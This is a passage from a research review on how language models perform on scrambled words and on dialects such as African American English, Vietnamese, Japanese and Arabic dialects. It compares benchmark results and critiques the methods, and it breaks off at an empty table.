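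Sperduti and Moreo also trained small BERT models from scratch, one on normal Wikipedia text and another on text with each word's inner letters in alphabetical order. After equal training, the first averaged 71.2% on a set of language tests and the second 67.5%. With four times as much training, the second reached 70.9%. But alphabetical order gives every word one fixed new spelling, so the model could learn these spellings like a code. The result shows that scrambled text retains most of the information a model needs, but it doesn't show that a model trained on normal text can unscramble it.

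*Word Form Matters* (2025) tests how well three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, recover a misspelled word internally. The researchers scrambled the inner letters of words with at least ten letters, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and compared the model's vector for each scrambled word with its vector for the original. The two vectors were almost the same by the last layer after light scrambling, but their similarity reached only about 0.5 after full scrambling. Replacing all the surrounding words with blanks made little difference.

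This seems compatible with both the BERT experiment and the emphasis that Tsuji and colleagues place on wider context. Long words contain enough letters to identify them without context, whereas a scrambled "form" could also be "from". Context could settle such cases, as the BERT experiment shows, but the Llama experiment shows that these models rarely need it for long words.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, extended this work to newer models, including Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B. They damaged prompts by shuffling letters inside words or by deleting, replacing or adding words. Shuffling was among the milder kinds of damage. They then replaced vectors in the damaged run with those from a clean run. In early layers, replacing vectors had the most effect at the damaged words. In later layers, it had more effect at the undamaged words and at the point where the answer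 begins. By then, other tokens have apparently drawn on the damaged words, so correcting those words comes too late.

A simple classifier could also estimate from the first layer whether the model would fail. The 10% of prompts it rated riskiest contained between 16% and 33% of all failures, depending on the model and the test. An application could use such a warning to ask the user to rephrase. However, the test mixed lightly and heavily damaged prompts, so the classifier may partly have measured how damaged each prompt was.

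## Standard English and African American English: the same reasoning questions twice

Much of the research on English dialects concerns African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which linguists also call African American English or African American Language. Some 33 million people speak it. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, give examples of its grammar: speakers may leave out a form of "to be", as in "she fun", or use "be" for something done regularly, as in "he be walking to school".

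In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models reason less accurately when a question is in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Their test, ReDial, has 1,216 questions, each written in both Standard English and AAVE, with the same correct answer.

### How speakers wrote the pairs

The researchers took the standard versions from seven existing tests, which cover four types of task:

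| Type | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 314 | Write a short Python function |
| Logic | 362 | Decide what follows from some statements |
| Maths | 300 | Solve a school word problem |
| Planning | 240 | Find the shortest time for a set of steps, some of which can overlap |

The researchers hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite the questions in a way that sounded natural to them, without changing numbers, names or code. For example, "How much money is John missing if he has $50" became "How much money John be missin' if he got $50". The speakers also rewrote the instructions, so a request to "encode" the answer between two markers became a request to "wrap it up" in them.

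One AAVE speaker wrote each version and another checked that it sounded natural. People who did not speak AAVE then checked the essential information. GPT-4o judged three times whether each rewrite was a valid paraphrase, and people rechecked any it rejected all three times. Faulty rewrites went back to the speakers until they all passed.

This process is more careful than the automatic one behind the learner-English rewrites, but some faults seem to have survived it. Lin and colleagues quote a maths problem in which a man sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday. The next sentence of the AAVE version compares gingerbread sales on the two days and adds that on Sunday he sold "15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o took this to mean 15 more than on Saturday and ran into a contradiction. The researchers count this as a reasoning error, but it is the natural reading of the sentence.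 The intended meaning was apparently 15 boxes in total, so the extra "more" caused the contradiction. The published samples also contain typos unrelated to dialect, such as "tehn" for "then".

### What the 2024 models lost

Lin and colleagues tested 13 models between September and December 2024. Average accuracy was 59.7% in Standard English and 52.9% in AAVE, a drop of 6.8 points, or 11% in relative terms. Every model did worse in AAVE, and Llama 3 8B was the only one whose difference could be due to chance. The table shows nine of the models. The last column gives the drop when the prompt also told the model to work step by step.

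| Model | Standard | AAVE | Drop | Drop, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 points | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 points | 5.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 points | 4.3 points |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | 6.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 points | 4.9 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.1% | 46.0% | 7.2 points | 10.1 points |
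| Phi-3 Small | 53.0% | 42.1% | 10.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8% | 27.4% | 11.4 points | 8.6 points |

Without the step-by-step instruction, the average drop was 6.9 points in programming, 6.2 in maths, 5.8 in logic and 9.0 in planning. (The study's summary tables swap the labels for maths and logic, so these figures follow its detailed results.)

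Some of the largest drops come mostly from one type of task. GPT-4o answered about 141 fewer questions correctly in AAVE, and about 113 of these were planning questions, on which its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. With the step-by-step instruction, its planning accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 66.2%. Planning questions are hard to answer without working through them, so the AAVE wording may have lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by making it answer immediately more often. Phi-3 Small's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 25.2% in programming but hardly changed in logic and planning.

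Other results suggest that the wording often affected the form of the answer. On one of the two logic tests, Mixtral scored 48.5% in Standard English and 11.0% in AAVE. Half of that test consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing on those alone would have earned 25%. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program could not read the form of many of Mixtral's answers. Lin and colleagues found that on programming tasks, GPT-4o sometimes missed the instruction to name its function "python_function" when the instruction was in AAVE. A function with the wrong name fails every test, even if the code is otherwise correct.

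AAVE wording could also raise scores. On one set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.0% in Standard English and 92.0% in AAVE. The model is very unlikely to interpret AAVE more accurately than Standard English, so the rewritten instructions probably changed its method of answering.

Badly formed answers would also cause errors in an application that reads answers automatically, so these losses are real. But because the overall drop includes them, it is a poor measure of how well a model understands questions in AAVE. The result for o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, is probably a better measure.

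### Whether misspelling or grammar explains the gap

Lin and colleagues first checked whether AAVE is simply less predictable to the models. They measured this by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each of the N tokens in the text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 9.4 on the Standard English questions and 17.5 on the AAVE ones.

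The researchers then added, deleted and replaced characters and words in the standard questions until their perplexity exceeded that of the AAVE versions. At similar perplexity, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium did worse on AAVE than on the altered standard text, but the smaller Phi-3 Mini did not. So for the two larger models, unpredictable text alone does not explain the gap. But average perplexity does not show which parts of a question cause difficulty. An unexpected greeting raises perplexity without affecting the answer, while one unclear comparison can prevent a model from solving a maths problem.

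To test grammar separately, they used Multi-VALUE (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), a program that rewrites Standard English using 189 rules covering 50 dialects. It is based on an atlas in which linguists recorded the grammar of varieties of English around the world. The program first labels each word's part of speech and its role in the sentence, then looks for places where a rule could apply. In "He speaks English", it finds a present-tense verb with a third-person singular subject and can remove the "s" to give "He speak English". Another rule turns "There's some food in the fridge" into "It's some food in the fridge". The program always applies a rule if the atlas marks the feature as obligatory in the chosen dialect, 60% of the time if the feature is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare.

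Lin and colleagues applied the AAVE rules to the standard questions at increasing densities and tested three GPT models and two Phi-3 models. Accuracy generally fell as they added features, but even at full density most models lost far less accuracy than on the speakers' rewrites. Phi-3 Mini was again the exception and lost more on the rule-made text.

They also asked models to rephrase each question in Standard English before answering. This generally raised accuracy, but scores on the AAVE versions stayed below what models scored on the standard versions without rephrasing. Rephrasing helped with the standard questions too, so part of the benefit must come from restating the problem rather than translating it. The remaining gap could mean that models translate AAVE imperfectly, or that some of the AAVE rewrites had lost information that no translation could restore.

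### Rules compared with speakers' own writing

Lin and colleagues conclude that rules miss much of what makes AAVE difficult for models. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that their rules leave out vocabulary, which is a large omission. Their rules also cannot choose a phrase to suit the context, as one speaker did when replacing "encode" with "wrap it up". The earlier program *VALUE* (2022) changes text as much as its rules allow, whereas speakers use more or fewer dialect features depending on the situation.

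Lin and colleagues looked for the pieces of text that best distinguished the AAVE versions from the standard ones. The top five were the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". The correlation between how often these appeared and the change in GPT-4o's performance was −0.32, compared with −0.26 for a list of well-known AAVE words. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them is small.

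In *Multi-VALUE*, Ziems and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with rules overstating the loss. On questions about a passage, BERT scored 77.2 in Standard English, 70.8 in rule-made Indian English, and 72.3 after speakers of Indian English corrected the rule-made questions. The two findings are compatible because the speakers were given different tasks. The *Multi-VALUE* speakers only corrected the program's mistakes, which made the text easier. The ReDial speakers rewrote the standard questions, adding idioms, greetings and new phrasing.

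The quality of the rules also varies by dialect. Speakers accepted at least 81% of the changes made by each tested rule, but a sentence with several changes is more likely to contain an unacceptable one. Speakers accepted only 66% of the rewritten Indian English questions without correction. Only one of the 72 people who checked the rules spoke the urban African American variety.

The ReDial speakers may also have used more dialect than they normally would, because they were asked to write in it. One ReDial logic question, about bears, contains "ain't", a double negative and "be" for "is" within a few lines. De Timmerman and colleagues took 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews with AAVE speakers, using only interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker. Even so, 37 of the excerpts contained none of five well-known grammatical features. The count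 leaves out vocabulary and pronunciation, and people may not write to a chatbot as they talk to a friend. Still, it suggests that many real messages are closer to Standard English than ReDial is, so models' performance may drop less on them.

Using text that people wrote in AAVE for their own purposes avoids this problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares 17,479 such tweets with Gemini's translations into Standard English, so any artificial wording is on the standard side. Gemma 3 27B gave a tweet and its translation the same sentiment label in 84.9% of cases. To see whether bad translations caused the disagreements, the researchers had Gemini translate the standard versions back into AAVE. They then counted only tweets whose label stayed the same after back-translation and whose back-translation sounded natural to AAVE speakers. Agreement on these tweets was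 86.6%, not clearly higher, so bad translation probably explains little of the disagreement. But sentiment depends on tone, which even a good translation can change, and unlike ReDial, this test has no fixed correct answers.

### The gap in newer models

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested newer models on a modified version of ReDial. Accuracy is the unweighted average of the four task types. The first three columns are for answers with step-by-step reasoning, and the last gives the drop for answers without it.

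| Model | Standard | AAVE | Drop | Drop, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 points | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 points | 3.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 points | 2.9 points |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
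| Gemma 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 points | 5.2 points |

The average drop with reasoning is 3.5 points, about half of what the 2024 models lost. GPT-5.5's relative drop is only 3.4%, but its errors rise by about a third, from 8.9 to 12.0 per hundred questions. Its drop is fairly even across subjects, ranging from 2.0 points in maths to 3.6 in logic. Overall, it is no smaller than the 2.6 points that o1-preview lost in 2024, though the two versions of the test are not identical.

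Faults like the one in the apple pie problem could account for GPT-5.5's whole gap if they affected about three in every hundred AAVE questions. Elle removed duplicates and repaired many inconsistencies. Some of the repairs tidied the standard text, for instance by having GPT-5 Mini correct the grammar of 150 maths problems and by adding missing capitals to logic questions. Elle does not state whether the AAVE versions were tidied too. If they were not, part of the gap reflects the tidying. AAVE speakers could settle much of this by reviewing the questions that strong models get right only in Standard English.

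Elle also compared AAVE with damaged standard text on nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. AAVE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while translation into other languages and five kinds of character noise lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. This supports the earlier finding that misspelling does not explain the gap. However, the noise included deleting 15% of all characters, and deleting 10% lowered the HellaSwag score of Pagnoni and colleagues' tokenizer model by 25 points. The drop from noise on ReDial is surprisingly small by comparison, so it is a doubtful basis for judging the effect of dialect.

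### Similar meaning, slightly more tokens

To find the source of the gap, Elle first checked whether the paired texts mean the same thing. An embedding model gave rule-made dialect text a similarity of more than 0.98 to its standard version, and AAVE tweets a similarity of 0.92 to their human translations, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. These scores rule out large differences in meaning in the texts tested, which did not include the ReDial questions. The measure is also too coarse to show that a reworded question still has the same answer. Tweets with 5% of their characters replaced at random scored 0.96, higher than the AAVE tweets, and an extra "more" could change the answer to a question while barely changing its embedding.

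In the next test, tokenizers used an average of 0.07 more tokens per word for the AAVE tweets than for the standard versions. That is a small difference compared with the effect of keyboard typos, which added about one token per word in Peters and Martins' measurements.

### Forcing the models to read letters

Even a small difference in tokens could matter if it affected important words. Elle therefore gave nine models the ReDial questions as single characters, so that both versions were split the same way. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. Elle concludes that the gap comes at least partly from what the models have learned, not just from how the tokenizer splits the question.

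The experiment supports that conclusion, but it does not rule out the tokenizer as a cause, because the models had learned from text split into ordinary tokens. If the tokenizer always split "finna", which means "about to", into two fragments that also occur in many unrelated words, the model might learn the word's meaning poorly. Spelling the word out letter by letter at the time of use would not fix that. Yang and colleagues found that models often rebuild a word's usual tokens from its letters in their early layers, so they may still use the poorly learned meaning.

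Reading text letter by letter also lowers accuracy in general, as Zheng and colleagues found, and this can hide a change in the gap. A fairer test would be to train models that differ only in their tokenizer, as TokSuite does. The TokSuite model that reads bytes had no advantage on Farsi, Turkish or Italian dialects, which is better evidence that the tokenizer is not the main cause. Elle trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments cannot show when in training the gap arises.

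### What the gradients measure

Elle also examined how the models would learn from each version of a question. During training, a model's loss on a text is the average of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token, so the loss is high when the model predicts the text badly. The gradient lists how the loss changes with each parameter, and training uses it to adjust the parameters. If two texts have similar gradients, training on either would change the model in similar ways.

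Elle compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers and compared the results by cosine similarity, where 1 again means the same direction. Gradients for the standard and AAVE versions of the same question had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated questions in standard English. Elle interprets this as evidence that dialect is harder for models to learn from.

A simpler explanation is that the loss depends on predicting the exact words, not on solving the problem. Two unrelated standard questions share common words, spellings and stock phrases, many of which are replaced in the AAVE version of a question. Different words should produce different gradients even if both texts are equally easy to learn from. Elle's controls support this explanation. Alternating capital and small letters leaves every word in place, yet it reduced the similarity to 0.29, lower than for AAVE.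 Comparing unrelated AAVE questions with each other would help test the explanation. If their similarity were also near 0.57, the gradients would mainly reflect shared style.

Measuring difficulty would require training on both kinds of text and comparing how quickly the loss falls. Elle does show that the loss starts higher for AAVE, by an average of 0.56, which corresponds to a perplexity about 1.75 times as high, close to what Lin and colleagues found. The models are clearly less familiar with AAVE text, but a model can also have the most to learn from unfamiliar text.

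### Reward models and dialect

The last stages of training often use a reward model, a separate model that scores replies so that training can favour the better ones. If it scored Standard English higher, training could pass that bias on to the language model. Elle gave ten reward models each ReDial question in Standard English and in AAVE, with the same correct answer. Eight gave one version significantly higher scores on average. Scores tended to be higher for Standard English in programming and for AAVE in logic and planning, but all the differences were small. Reward models learn to compare replies to the same question, so a difference between two wordings of the question may have little effect on training.

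Elle also had the reward models score single words and word pieces as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in the dialect texts scored higher than those found only in the standard texts. But the lists contained words as different as "lil" and "regardless", so the scores may reflect meaning more than dialect.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) varied the replies as well as the prompts, which is closer to how training uses reward models. They used rules to translate 1,843 prompts into AAVE, along with a better and a worse reply to each. With the AAVE versions, the 17 reward models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. All 17 scored standard replies higher than their AAVE translations, even when the prompt was in AAVE.

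The translation rules may have caused part of this preference. Besides changing grammar, they respelled words to imitate pronunciation, so that "upload" became "uploat" in one reply. Reward models may score such replies lower because the respellings look like typos. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, the preference was no longer consistent. Nine reward models favoured AAVE, six favoured Standard English and two showed no clear preference. Most of these texts were tweets, scored without any prompt, so they are a poor match for the replies that reward models normally score.

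## Six Vietnamese dialect groups, and dialects in other languages

ReDial compares one dialect with one standard, so it can't show whether models lose more on dialects that differ more from the standard. Vietnamese allows that comparison because its standard is based on Northern speech, while other regions have many words of their own. *ViDia2Std* (Ta, Dinh and Nguyen, 2026) gives the dialect sentence "Gấy tau nỏ biết mi mô", which means "My wife doesn't know you". The standard version, "Vợ tao không biết mày đâu", shares only one of its six words with the dialect sentence, "biết" (know). Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the dialect sentence as "I don't know where you are" and Claude Sonnet 4 as "I don't know what you're saying". Both translated the standard version correctly.

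Tran and colleagues built a test called VialectBench from 400 items in standard Vietnamese, 100 for each of four tasks. The tasks are naming the emotion in a social media post, judging whether a claim follows from a news text, answering a question by quoting a Wikipedia passage, and answering a multiple-choice question about a school reading text. Native speakers or long-term residents of six regions rewrote every item in their dialect, which gave 2,400 rewrites. They changed only the post, the claim, or the question and its answer options, leaving the passages in standard Vietnamese and the correct answers the same.

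The researchers tested GPT-4o and nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Dialect lowered the average score by 2.82 points. The study gives this as a percentage, but it is an absolute drop. The average score on the standard language was about 62, so the relative drop was about 4.5%.

### Perplexity as a measure of distance

To measure how far each rewrite was from the standard, Tran and colleagues compared the perplexity of the two versions for one small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B:

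perplexity ratio = perplexity of the rewrite / perplexity of the standard version

A ratio of 2 means the model was as uncertain as if it had twice as many tokens to choose from at each step. The next table gives the average ratio for each dialect group beside the average loss of the ten models.

| Dialect group | Area | Perplexity ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | Northern Vietnam | 0.926 | −0.42 points (a gain) |
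| Southern | Ho Chi Minh City, the Southeast, the Mekong Delta | 1.493 | 1.81 points |
| South-Central | Da Nang to Binh Thuan | 1.903 | 2.44 points |
| North-Central I | Thanh Hoa | 1.905 | 2.23 points |
| North-Central II | Nghe An, Ha Tinh | 2.726 | 4.73 points |
| North-Central III | Quang Binh, Quang Tri, Thua Thien Hue | 3.334 | 6.17 points |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.99, which suggests that models tend to lose more accuracy the less familiar the wording is. If that held generally, a developer could estimate the loss in a new dialect from ordinary text, without writing any test questions.

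Six groups cannot establish such a law, especially since all six are rewrites of the same 400 items. The ratio also depends on how heavily the rewriters in each region changed the text. Replacing more words raises perplexity and makes accidental changes of meaning more likely, so the ratio and the loss could rise together even if perplexity had no effect. The ratio depends on the averaging method too. Dividing each group's average perplexity by the average for the standard text gives nearly equal ratios for North-Central II (2.76) and North-Central III (2.82), although their losses differ by 1.4 points.

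Higher ratios also don't consistently match larger losses when the results are grouped by task. Judging claims had a high ratio of 2.24 but the smallest loss, 1.45 points, while multiple choice had the lowest ratio, 1.44, but a loss of 2.55 points. Some models had little accuracy to lose on the claims. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored exactly 33% in the standard and all six dialects, the score a model would get by always choosing the same one of three answers.

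Research on other languages and dialects is divided on how closely perplexity tracks accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that Singaporean English had both the largest rise in perplexity and the largest loss of accuracy. *Small Models, Big Impact* (2025), on languages with little training text, found a moderate link between a similar measure and task performance in one model and a weaker link in another. In Elle's experiments, African American English raised models' uncertainty about the next token by 0.29 on average and character noise raised it by 0.22, but the dialect reduced accuracy far more. That comparison relies on the surprisingly mild noise results questioned in the previous section.

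*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind's Gopher models had higher perplexity on tweets associated with African American English than on tweets associated with white users. Larger models had lower perplexity on both, but the gap stayed about the same. *Classist Tools* (2024) found a similar gap by social class, with lower perplexity on the speech of higher-class characters in British and American shows. Neither result measures how many more mistakes a model would make on a task.

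### Small models and GPT-4o

The loss varies widely between models. Each figure below is an average over the four tasks, and the figures in the third and fourth columns are also averaged over the six dialect groups.

| Model | Standard score | Average loss | Relative drop | Loss in North-Central III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 41.0 | 4.5 points | 11.0% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.8 | 4.4 points | 6.5% | 10.4 points |
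| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 | 2.7 points | 4.0% | 5.6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 52.8 | 3.8 points | 7.1% | 9.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5 | 2.5 points | 3.4% | 5.3 points |
| Vistral 7B | 51.3 | 1.5 points | 3.0% | 3.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 1.0 point | 1.3% | 1.9 points |

GPT-4o had the highest score and the smallest average loss. Its largest loss, 2.0 points, was in the Southern group, which has the second-lowest perplexity ratio, so distance from the standard predicted its losses poorly. Vistral, a model adapted to Vietnamese, also lost little, but it scored only 19% on the standard claims, which is below chance.

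The researchers tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and no newer large model. Current models may well lose even less on these tasks.

Answering questions about a passage was the most fragile task, with an average loss of 5.2 points. Tran and colleagues suggest that models have trouble matching a question in dialect to a passage in standard Vietnamese. Weak models account for much of this loss. In the North-Central II dialect, Qwen2.5 0.5B fell from 38.9 to 18.7 and Mistral from 54.3 to 30.5. These two drops make up more than half of the ten models' total loss in that dialect.

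Across the four Central groups (North-Central I to III and South-Central), 6.54% of answers were correct in standard Vietnamese but wrong in dialect (harmful flips). The average score fell by only 3.9 points, so some answers must also have changed from wrong to right. The two figures are not exactly comparable because, on the passage questions, the flip count requires an exact match while the score gives partial credit.

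### Whether the rewrites kept the meaning

Two reviewers checked each rewrite. They judged that 72.1% fully kept the meaning, 21.4% partly kept it and 6.5% did not. They rated only 58.4% as fully authentic dialect. So many rewrites lost some meaning that this alone could explain an average drop of 2.82 points.

GPT-4o's results suggest that faulty rewrites don't explain most of the loss in accuracy. GPT-4o scored half a point higher in dialect than in the standard language on the passage questions, and it lost only 0.2 points on multiple choice. If rewriting into dialect had made many of these questions unanswerable, GPT-4o should have lost accuracy too, unless it could guess the answers from the passages. Most of the smaller models' losses on these two tasks therefore probably come from their difficulty with dialect. GPT-4o's largest loss was 2.8 points, on judging claims. A slight change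 in a claim's meaning can change the correct answer, so faulty rewrites may be partly responsible for that loss.

The test probably overstates the loss on everyday messages, because the researchers used a dialect dictionary to pick items with many words that vary by region. It is also small, with only 100 items per task, so one answer changes a model's task score by one point. GPT-4o's average loss is about four answers in 400. The Northern gain of 0.42 points is too small to count as a benefit of dialect.

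### Japanese dialects in text and speech

A model can sometimes respond well to a sentence it has only partly understood. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who says they ate something today and names the food in dialect. The reply "Was it good?" fits whether or not the model knows the word. The researchers therefore had models translate 20 Japanese dialects into English, which requires understanding the whole sentence. In the Tsugaru dialect, for example, the word for "annoying" is "taigi" instead of the standard Japanese "mendokusai".

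The researchers define robustness as a ratio:

robustness = dialect score / standard score

Robustness is 1 minus the relative drop, so a score of 0.84 means a relative drop of 16%. The researchers first tested four language models on written sentences. They then connected each model to Whisper, a speech recognition model, through a small trained adapter so it could also translate recordings. The sentences came in two sets, read by speakers of partly different dialects. The table gives robustness by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

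| Language model | Text, set 1 | Speech, set 1 | Text, set 2 | Speech, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.839 | 0.698 | 0.725 | 0.640 |
| LLM-jp 7.2B | 0.857 | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.779 |
| Sarashina 3B | 0.840 | 0.757 | 0.810 | 0.726 |
| Swallow 8B | 0.845 | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

Models were less robust in speech than in text in seven of the eight comparisons. Across dialects and models, robustness in text and in speech correlated at 0.848 by BLEU and 0.910 by BLEURT, a score that compares meaning. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that a speech model's handling of dialect comes partly from the language model inside it. Consistent with this, Llama was the least robust in both text and speech. But the four text models hardly differ on the first set, so much of the correlation may reflect that some dialects are hard for every model.

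The speech ratios are also flawed because they compare people speaking dialect with a synthetic voice speaking standard Japanese. The collection of recordings contains no standard Japanese, so the researchers generated it with a text-to-speech program. Any effect of the synthetic voice therefore becomes part of the apparent dialect loss. Some ratios were well above 1, which the researchers attribute to that voice.

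Robustness ratios also depend on the scoring method. For Llama's text translations of the first set, the ratio was 0.839 by BLEU but 0.948 by BLEURT. Robustness figures therefore can't be compared between studies that scored answers differently.

Training the adapter on dialect recordings generally improved robustness, even though the researchers trained on one set of sentences and tested on the other. Training Whisper's encoder as well improved it further, especially for Tsugaru. But that version also trained for twice as many steps with the same amount of data per step, which may account for some of the improvement.

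### Arabic and wider surveys

Arabic speakers usually write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic and speak a regional dialect. In *AraDiCE*, Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024) machine-translated existing tests into standard Arabic and two dialects, and had people correct about 45,000 items. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3 8B scored 85% in English, 74% in standard Arabic, 73% in Egyptian and 71% in Levantine, so most of its loss came from the change from English to standard Arabic. Jais 13B, a model built for Arabic, scored 57% in standard Arabic and 49% in both dialects on another reading test.

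For *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had people translate 3,135 exam questions into five dialects without machine translation. The 19 models tested averaged 62.8% in English, 51.9% in standard Arabic and 47.7% in the dialects. The researchers also measured the distance between versions by word overlap, which doesn't depend on a language model. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that two versions share divided by the number that occur in either.

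| Dialect | Word overlap with standard Arabic | Loss from standard Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi | 0.70 | 3.7 points |
| Emirati | 0.61 | 2.1 points |
| Egyptian | 0.59 | 3.0 points |
| Syrian | 0.51 | 5.3 points |
| Moroccan | 0.41 | 6.9 points |

As in Vietnamese, the most distant dialects had the largest losses, though Saudi doesn't fit the order. *AL-QASIDA* (2025), which tested nine models on eight varieties of Arabic, found that no measurable feature of the input text correlated well with performance. It also covered how well models write in dialect, which may depend less on the input.

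Telling the models which dialect a question was in lowered their average accuracy by about two points. Model size made little difference to the absolute drop between standard Arabic and the dialects. Altakrori and colleagues later added two versions of the newer Jais 2. The 8-billion-parameter version lost 3.7 points and the 70-billion-parameter version lost 3.5, although the larger version scored about 12 points higher.

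The widest survey is *DIALECTBENCH*, in which Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024) combined existing datasets for 281 language varieties and ten tasks. They mostly tested mBERT and XLM-R, which are much older and smaller than current models. After being trained in English to classify texts by topic, the models scored on average 12.5% lower, in relative terms, on other varieties than on the main variety of the same group. For Kurdish the gap was 60.6%. When they trained the models on the main variety of each group instead, the Kurdish gap reversed to −61.3%. They attribute such swings mainly to the uneven quality of the training data. Some of the varieties are separate languages or use different scripts, so these gaps don't come from dialect alone.

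## Training on artificial misspellings to handle real dialects

Many dialects have too little written text to train a model on, but standard text is plentiful and a program can easily misspell it. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) tested whether such artificial misspellings prepare a model for real dialects. They continued pretraining Llama 2 7B on German, Italian and Arabic web text, which they altered in different ways, and then tested the model on dialects of each language.

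### Five versions of the training text

The table shows what each version does to the German question "Regnet es heute" ("Will it rain today").

| Version | What the program does | Result | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | Nothing | Regnet es heute | Reg, net, es, heute |
| Character noise | Inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps letters, with at most one edit per word | Regnet es helte | Reg, net, es, hel, te |
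| BPE dropout | Keeps the spelling but splits words differently | Regnet es heute | Reg, net, es, he, ute |
| Token replacement | Puts a random token in place of another | Regzu es heute | Reg, zu, es, heute |
| Sound changes | Replaces letters with ones that sound similar | Regnet ec höuta | Reg, net, ec, hö, uta |

BPE dropout randomly skips some merges in byte-pair encoding, so the model sees correctly spelled words split into unusual pieces. The sound changes come from a program that Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) used in *DialUp!*. Clean text is the control because every version gives the model more German, Italian or Arabic, so a comparison with the untrained model alone could not show what the alterations contribute.

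None of the versions imitates a particular dialect. But the South Tyrolean form of the question replaces "heute" with "heinte", which the tokenizer splits into "he" and "inte". Like "helte", this spelling breaks up a familiar token.

To compare types of alteration fairly, Srivastava and Chiang tried to make them equally strong. For character noise, they left half of the documents unchanged and altered from none to all of the words in the rest, so about a quarter of all words had an error. They measured how much this increased the number of tokens, then adjusted BPE dropout and the sound changes to produce a similar increase. Token replacement doesn't change the number of tokens, so they set its rate at 5% by judgement.

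The matching is less informative for Arabic because Llama 2's tokenizer already splits Arabic almost into single letters, at 5.43 tokens per word. Putting an error in a quarter of the words raises this only to 5.48, compared with a rise from 1.78 to 1.96 in German.

### Why the classifiers saw only standard text

After training, the researchers froze the language model and trained a simple classifier for each task on the model's vectors. One task was to identify what a user wants from a voice assistant. The classifier for this task learned from about 43,000 requests in the standard language and then labeled requests in dialect. If it had also learned from dialect requests, it could have picked up dialect words itself, and a high score would not have shown that the language model's vectors had improved.

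One South Tyrolean request, "stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah", is for an alarm at 10 in the morning. The classifier chose "book a restaurant" when it used the untrained model's vectors, and "set an alarm" when it used vectors from the model trained on character noise.

The researchers used classifiers instead of prompts because prompted results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. But this means their experiment does not test how well the model replies to someone who writes in dialect.

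### How much of the gain comes from noise

Accuracy on requests in Bavarian, South Tyrolean and Swiss German averaged 61.1% before training, 65.4% after training on clean text and 71.2% after training on text with character noise. Accuracy on standard German rose from 94.2% to 95.5% with either kind of training. Training with character noise therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between standard German and the dialects. Its advantage over clean text was largest for Swiss German, where accuracy rose from 53.0% to 60.0% with character noise but fell to 51.9% with clean text.

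The other tasks were finding names, labelling parts of a request such as the time (slot filling), and identifying the topic or sentiment of a text. Training on altered text did better than training on clean text in only 17 of 36 comparisons, and seven of those 17 came from the nine comparisons that used character noise. Srivastava and Chiang report that training improved the dialect score in 43 of 45 comparisons and present this as evidence that altered text reliably helps, but nine of those 45 comparisons are for training on clean text.

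The next table averages the published dialect scores over the three tasks for each language.

| Training text | German | Italian | Arabic | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
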